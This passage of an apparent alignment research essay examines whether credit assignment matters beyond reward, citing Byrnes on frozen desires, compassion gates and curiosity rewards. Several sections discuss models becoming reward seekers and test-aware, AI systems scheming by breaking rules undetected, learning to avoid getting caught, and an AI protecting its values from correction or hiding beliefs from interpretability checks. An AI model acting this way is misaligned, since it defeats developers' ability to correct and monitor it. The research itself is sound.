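Turner limited his argument to learning algorithms that don't plan, but such an algorithm can produce a network that plans. Suppose the left arm of a two-armed bandit gives reward 80 per cent of the time and the right arm 20 per cent. A simple network with no input learns by policy gradient to pull the left arm. If the probabilities are then swapped, it keeps pulling left until further training slowly changes its behaviour. It has learned an action that used to bring reward, as Turner's account predicts.

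If the network has a memory of its recent pulls and rewards, and the arms swap at random during training, on average once every 100 pulls, the best policy is no longer a fixed action. After a long run of successes, the network should keep pulling the same arm through two failures in a row, because bad luck is still more likely than a swap. After a third failure, the probability that the arms have swapped is just over one half, so the network should change arms. Policy gradient can train a network to do this, and the network will then follow the reward from arm to arm even after its weights have stopped changing. Researchers call this meta-learning because one learning process has produced another.

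The learning rule is equally simple in both cases. The second network responds to reward because it has memory and the source of reward in its environment keeps moving. Large language models have something like this memory, because they can read the results of their earlier attempts in the same conversation. Their training tasks also differ in what earns reward, so a model that can work out the grading rule in an unfamiliar task has an advantage over one with fixed habits. Reward-seeking is therefore possible under policy gradient but not inevitable, because a fixed habit earns just as much with less computation when the source of reward never moves.

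### Other runs and other learning rules

The upward trend in the grader gap comes from a single run of a single family of models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not replicate the effect. A negative result with this method is hard to interpret, because Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training recipe extensively before they got reliable results. Olmo's reinforcement learning may also have been too short or too narrow to produce the effect, as the toy model would suggest.

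A related sign, how often a model mentions that it might be undergoing a test, did increase in the Olmo family. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* compares two 32-billion-parameter models that differ only in about three additional weeks of reinforcement learning on the same data. The model with more training mentioned this possibility about twice as often. As with o3, awareness of a test doesn't show that the model acts to please the grader. The two Olmo results are therefore compatible, and together they suggest that models can start to think more about evaluation well before their behaviour follows the grader.

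Even in o3, a rise across four checkpoints doesn't show where the curve would end with more training. The gap in the promise task was 78 points at the late checkpoint, and it could level off there, continue towards 100, or fall once the model's other skills caught up. Only the last checkpoints of a much longer run could distinguish these outcomes.

Højmark and colleagues also didn't compare different ways of assigning credit. Researchers could do this by training two copies of one pretrained model on the same tasks with the same rewards. One copy could use GRPO, which gives every token in an answer the same credit, and the other could use PPO with a critic that estimates credit token by token. Researchers would measure the grader gap throughout both runs. If credit assignment affects only speed, the gap should eventually reach the same size in both.

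## Human drives, brain-like learners and updates that stop

The experiment with GRPO and PPO would compare two ways of assigning credit in otherwise similar networks. Brains differ from those networks much more than the networks differ from each other. People are also the most familiar learners that keep updating on innate drives for decades, so human lives are a natural place to look for evidence on whether enough training erases the effects of credit assignment.

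### What human lives can show

Byrnes thinks that people mostly end up with the patterns of thought and behaviour that suit their innate drives. In *Heritability, behaviorism, and within-lifetime RL*, he attributes this to how much "shaking the jar" happens over a long life. People move house, change jobs and fall in love, and in doing so they briefly try many new patterns, including some they didn't encounter as children. He accepts that regional accents and some childhood phobias are exceptions.

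He also cites identical twins, whose personalities he says are about equally similar whether they grew up in one family or in different families in the same country. But he thinks an identical twin of Nelson Mandela who had spent his whole life among the Yanomami of the Amazon would probably have had quite different goals.

Twins can't settle the question about credit assignment, though, because their genes give them the same learning algorithm as well as the same drives. You would expect them to be similar whether or not the algorithm matters. A proper test would compare two learners with the same drives but different algorithms.

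A human lifetime may also be too short to reveal much about the limit of training. One reader of Byrnes's post objected that a person who starts in one region of possible rewards might need more than a lifetime to reach another. Christian, Nasvytis and colleagues caution that reinforcement learning is a powerful model of how animals learn in brief, controlled experiments, but doesn't readily explain how their behaviour develops over a whole life. People are better evidence of how updates can stop while the rest of life goes on.

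### Too much updating and too little

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (August 2025), Byrnes argues that a brain-like AI system can go wrong if its desires are updated too much or too little. If they are updated too much, they come to fit even the errors in the reward. For example, if human feedback is part of the reward, the system might kidnap people's families to get good feedback.

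The obvious remedy is to stop updating the desires at some point while the system keeps learning about the world. Byrnes's design allows this because, unlike an ordinary policy gradient network, it updates beliefs and desires separately. Byrnes thinks a system with frozen desires could still be very capable because it can plan ahead without new desires, although its learned habits depend partly on updates to its desires.

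One drawback of stopping the updates is path dependence, but Byrnes considers this minor compared with the problem he calls concept extrapolation. Suppose training gives a system a strong desire to be helpful, and then the updates stop. Its concept of helpfulness is a loose set of associations that keep changing as the system learns. Eventually, it will face a case where those associations conflict, such as whether to talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith.

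A person in that position can think about each option and notice how it feels, in effect consulting their innate drives again. A system whose desires no longer respond to any reward can't do this. Byrnes suggests it might form a preference almost at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace the old concept with new ones it has no feelings about.

One reader replied that Claude Opus, a language model, already reasons in detail about unfamiliar moral cases. Byrnes agrees that current language models are basically fine in this respect. He thinks this is mainly because they imitate human writing, and he expects that influence to shrink as reinforcement learning plays a larger part.

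In July 2026, Byrnes restated the problem as a dilemma in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. If the updates continue, new technology will eventually create situations where the reward no longer matches what its designers intended. If they stop, the earlier updates lose their meaning as the system's understanding changes. Both options seem unacceptable to him, but he leans towards letting most updates continue, because that is how people live. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) reach a similar conclusion on practical grounds in *Position*. They argue that a deployed agent that can't act optimally but still receives a reward signal should never stop learning, because conditions keep changing.

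### Why early stopping is too crude

Engineers often stop training early to prevent overfitting, in which a model learns the real pattern in its data first and the noise later. Early stopping can handle errors in a reward the same way only if the system learns the intended aim before the unintended one.

Byrnes doubts that it will. Suppose a system loses reward whenever somebody notices it has misled them. It could learn to avoid misleading people or to avoid getting caught. Both aims require a model of what the other person believes, so honesty isn't obviously the simpler one. He expects the system to first learn to avoid getting caught, because getting caught directly annoys the other person. Stopping the updates early would then preserve that aim instead of honesty.

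Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) give a proof in favour of early stopping in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, though it concerns a slightly different problem. They optimised policies for a flawed reward in small simulated environments and measured how well the policies did on the true reward. In 19.3 per cent of experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell as optimisation continued.

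Their method for preventing the fall is geometric. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less, so that a policy is a point in space and a reward is a direction. Optimisation first moves straight in the direction of the flawed reward. Eventually it reaches a boundary, where no policy can go further that way, and has to turn. Let φ (phi) be the angle between the current path and the flawed reward, and suppose the true reward is at most an angle θ away from the flawed one. In the worst case, the path makes an angle of φ + θ with the true reward, so the true reward could start to fall when

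φ + θ > 90°

If θ is 30°, training has to stop once φ exceeds 60°. At that angle, the flawed reward is rising at half its fastest possible rate for a given change in behaviour. This rule prevented the fall in true reward in every experiment. But it stops training as soon as any possible true reward might fall, and on average it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment.

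The rule protects behaviour in the training environment, whatever aim lies behind it. If people catch every lie in training, a reward for honesty and a reward for not getting caught rank all policies in the same order. θ is then zero, so the rule never stops training early, whichever aim the system has learned. Karwowski and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with Byrnes's doubt. Byrnes is more interested in selective stopping, which blocks some updates to desires and allows others.

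### Avoiding an experience on purpose

Byrnes's refusal to try cigarettes is an example of selective stopping. Suppose he values smoking at −1, but a cigarette would give him a reward of +1. If each experience corrects half of the error, one cigarette would raise his estimate to 0 and a second would raise it to 0.5. If he never smokes, the estimate stays at −1, while his other experiences keep updating his other desires.

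The corridor robot also misses a large reward, but only because it never discovers it. Someone who avoids cigarettes knows about the reward and stays away because of what it would do to them. The foresight that lets a capable agent pursue rewards it has never received can also help it avoid a reward permanently.

Byrnes calls this deliberate incomplete exploration. An AI system that does it could protect good desires from a flawed reward or bad desires from correction, so it could help or hurt the designers. Unlike people, who have no comparable way to edit their brains, a system with access to its own code might also lower its learning rate, build a successor with different update rules, or add a way to inspect updates and undo them before they take effect.

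### Whether agents protect their present values

The usual argument that agents will protect their values starts from goals about the future. Byrnes imagines a man who wants to prevent nuclear war and is several years into a disarmament project. Somebody offers him a drug that would make him content with the world as it is. He refuses, because the project would fail if he stopped caring about it. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal about the distant future, and it is why Turner expects a robot that wants to clear up rubbish to leave the camera alone.

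Byrnes considers this a very strong default but not a certainty. An agent may also have desires that aren't about the distant future, and these can lead it to accept or even seek a change in what it wants. People fear brainwashing, and some young radicals tell their friends to shoot them if they ever become conservative. Yet many people are glad that their desires changed over the decades, and call it growing wiser. Byrnes admits that a cynic could say they are rationalising a change they had no choice about.

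Another reader doubted that the human example carries over to much more capable systems, arguing that ordinary people don't pursue their goals hard enough to think of protecting them. This is a reasonable objection to using people to predict how often advanced systems would accept changes to their desires. But it doesn't refute Byrnes's narrower point that an agent can have long-term goals and still accept such changes.

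An agent must also be able to protect its values. Somebody who wants to avoid cigarettes controls what goes into their mouth. A language model in training typically doesn't choose its prompts, its rewards or its learning rate, and developers can train it on answers that it didn't write. In reinforcement learning it has some influence, because the updates depend on its answers. But to protect its values this way, it would have to avoid the dangerous answers almost perfectly. If it slipped once in 10,000 answers and gave 256 answers per training step, it would slip two or three times in 100 steps. Each slip that earned a high reward would make the next one more likely.

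The possibility that a model will try to preserve its values is therefore a weak objection to the convergence argument when developers control the training and the model still makes occasional mistakes. The objection is stronger for a system that keeps learning after release and chooses much of its own experience.

### Fears that confirm themselves

Some updates fail even though the learner repeatedly has the relevant experience. Byrnes's explanation depends on a hypothesis about the brain from his preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026). He proposes that innate circuits in areas such as the brainstem directly detect certain things, such as a spider scuttling across the field of view, and produce a bodily reaction. A separate circuit learns to predict that reaction from whatever else is going on. If a spider once jumps out from an exercise bike, the predictor learns to treat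 the bike as weak evidence of a spider. The prediction alone can also trigger the reaction.

In a simplified version, let f be the predicted fear and r the reaction that actually occurs. The predictor learns by the rule

f ← f + α(r − f)

Suppose the innate circuit does not respond to harmless spiders, so r is 0. With α at 0.1, ten encounters reduce the fear to about 35 per cent of its original strength. But if the prediction itself triggers the reaction, r equals f and the error is zero, so the fear would persist through any number of encounters.

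Real fears are less rigid than this. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* notes that the reaction to a real spider is generally stronger than the anticipation of it. Byrnes claims only that people may not unlearn the fear, perhaps even after thousands of repetitions, and that unlearning it might take carefully designed exposure therapy. He relates this to what the writer Scott Alexander called "trapped priors" in 2021.

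If Byrnes is right, self-confirming fears are a bigger problem for the convergence argument than the non-smoker's case. A defender can say that the non-smoker hasn't explored enough, but the person with the phobia keeps meeting spiders and still doesn't learn, because their prediction has replaced the signal that would correct it.

### Compassion and the distant aliens

Byrnes's example of compassion is a thought experiment about Omega, an all-powerful being who offers him a button each day. On the first day, pressing it puts an annoying speck of dust in the eye of an alien so far away that no signal from it could ever reach us. In exchange, Omega permanently protects 100,000 people from HIV. Byrnes presses it. The offers get worse each day, and by the tenth, the button would destroy a planet of billions of happy, peaceful aliens, and his spouse would get a small bubble tea in return. Byrnes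 refuses, even though nobody would ever find out.

Byrnes compares himself with an AI system in a laboratory that sometimes breaks rules without getting caught. Each time, the system achieves its goal and the reward function doesn't penalise the violation, so training strengthens the habit and worse violations follow. The system has what *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* calls a behaviourist reward, one that depends only on visible behaviour and the state of the world. Byrnes claims that his own reward also depends on what he is thinking. The thought of the suffering aliens is unpleasant to him in itself, even though he will never meet them.

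It is puzzling that such a reaction lasts. According to *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, people have innate reactions to human faces, voices and ways of walking, which together signal that another person is there. The aliens will never trigger any of these, so ordinary learning should teach the brain that distant suffering doesn't matter.

Byrnes's proposed answer in 2025 was that the circuit that predicts these social reactions learns only while the innate detectors register a person. At other times its learning rate is zero, but it still responds to thoughts. Suppose the correct prediction is 1 when a suffering friend is in the room and 0 when the friend is far away, because the detectors then register nobody. A circuit that always learns and can tell the two cases apart eventually gets both right. A circuit gated in Byrnes's way also learns to predict 1 for the friend in the room,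 but its prediction for the absent friend is whatever carries over from that case, perhaps 0.8. More experience of the same kind won't remove this difference between the circuits. In this example, the rule for when to learn affects what the circuit converges to as well as how fast it learns.

Byrnes partly revised his interpretation in July 2026. He still thinks the account is correct but incomplete, and he no longer connects stopped updates with kindness in general. On their own, stopped updates lead to things like phobias and risk aversion. He now says the Omega case depends on the reward function responding to the right thing, which is the belief that the aliens are happy.

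Readers also questioned how far compassion explains good behaviour. One thought that at least 1 to 5 per cent of people would keep pressing the button, and that fear of punishment and dependence on others explain much of people's good behaviour. Another pointed out that for most of history, people lived beside slaves and saw them suffer every day without objecting. Byrnes agreed with much of this. He uses compassion to show that a learner can care about others at all, and he treats indifference as the default, which needs no special explanation. That answers the point about how common compassion is, but the history of slavery shows that being near someone who is suffering isn't enough to produce it.

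The gate is still a hypothesis. One commenter found a reward based on the brain's own model plausible for spatial tasks, such as moving an object, but doubted that one exists for anything as complicated as caring about other minds. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* endorses Byrnes's broader division of the brain into one system that learns and another, mostly hardwired, that sets its goals and rewards. That endorsement isn't direct evidence that compassion depends on a gate.

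### The same reward code in two learners

Rewards that depend on thoughts complicate the idea of writing human drives into a reward function and training an ordinary network on it. Some drives cause little trouble. For example, code that subtracts a point when a sensor detects damage to a robot's arm gives the same number whichever algorithm controls the arm.

Curiosity is different because its reward depends on what the learner can already predict. Lecture slides from McGill University describe a reward for reaching situations that the learner's own model of the world predicts poorly. Suppose the reward is the squared prediction error and a door opening counts as 1. When the door opens, a robot that predicted 0.9 receives 0.01, while a robot that predicted 0.5 receives 0.25. The second robot's reward is 25 times as large, although the code, the situation and the action are the same. The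 reward for the same event also shrinks as each robot learns to predict it, which breaks Watkins and Dayan's condition of a fixed environment. A robot may get stuck in front of a screen of random static, which it can never learn to predict.

In people, rewards of this kind could easily outnumber the ones that others provide. In Byrnes's example, a child who enjoys defiant thoughts might have 3,000 of them a day, each rewarded immediately. The parents can praise the child a few times a day, without knowing what the child is thinking, and the child may not even enjoy the praise. Two children with the same parents and rules could therefore receive very different reward signals, though these figures are only illustrative.

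Compassion is harder to transfer than curiosity, because the reward code has to detect from the learner's internal activity that it believes a friend is suffering. Engineers could try to find that concept in a trained network and label it, or they could build the system to have humanlike emotions and use those to identify the concept. The two methods might produce different rewards, even though both are meant to copy the same human drive.

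Training can also stop reward code from reading a learner's thoughts correctly. Byrnes argues in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (February 2026) that brains partly avoid this problem because beliefs and desires are in different places and learn in different ways. In a brain-like system, a reward that responds to the belief that a friend is suffering changes what the system wants, which might lead it to help the friend, but doesn't directly change the belief. In a language model, the same weights hold both beliefs and desires. With the same reward code, an update could therefore raise the reward by changing how the model represents the friend's suffering, so that the code no longer recognises it.

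Byrnes later added that if a brain-like system happens to have a thought that escapes detection, reward can reinforce that thought too. People also shut out other people's suffering when thinking about it is unpleasant. Separating beliefs from desires probably makes the problem less severe but doesn't remove it.

For drives like these, "same reward, different learner" is not well defined. Two learners that run the same code can receive different rewards for the same behaviour. Giving them the same rewards doesn't help, because those rewards would match the thoughts of at most one of them. Schulz's twins, which received identical rewards, had a similar problem.

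### Counting the gate as part of the reward

A defender of the convergence argument can reply that the rules for when to learn are part of the reward function. Two learners would then have the same reward function only if they also had the same gates. The two compassion circuits would no longer be a counterexample, because the circuit that learned all the time would have a different reward function from the gated one.

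The reply has some mathematical support. In temporal-difference learning, the prediction error is zero, and nothing changes, when r = V(s) − γV(s'), so a designer could imitate a closed gate by giving exactly this reward. But this is another reward that depends on the learner's internal state, because it is calculated from the learner's current value estimates. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the next situation has an estimated value of 1. A robot that values its current situation at 0.9 needs a reward of 0 to leave its estimate unchanged, while a robot that values it at 0.5 needs −0.4. A single number also can't stop the compassion circuit from learning while other circuits continue, so each circuit would need its own signal.

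Counting gates as part of the reward gives up much of the claim that only the reward signal matters, because a gate helps determine which connections change after a reward, which is part of credit assignment. If Byrnes's hypothesis is right, engineers who wanted to build a system with humanlike compassion would have to copy the gate as well as the drive. They might also need to keep beliefs and desires separate, so that the reward could depend on a belief without training the system to hide it.

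A defender of the convergence argument can still make a narrower claim: once the drives and gates are fixed, the remaining details of credit assignment affect only how fast the learner learns. One such detail is whether it adjusts its connections by backpropagation or by a local rule like those that might operate in synapses. Byrnes's account is compatible with this claim. To test the claim, researchers would need to train two learners with identical drives and gates but different rules for adjusting their connections, for long enough to see whether their values still differed.
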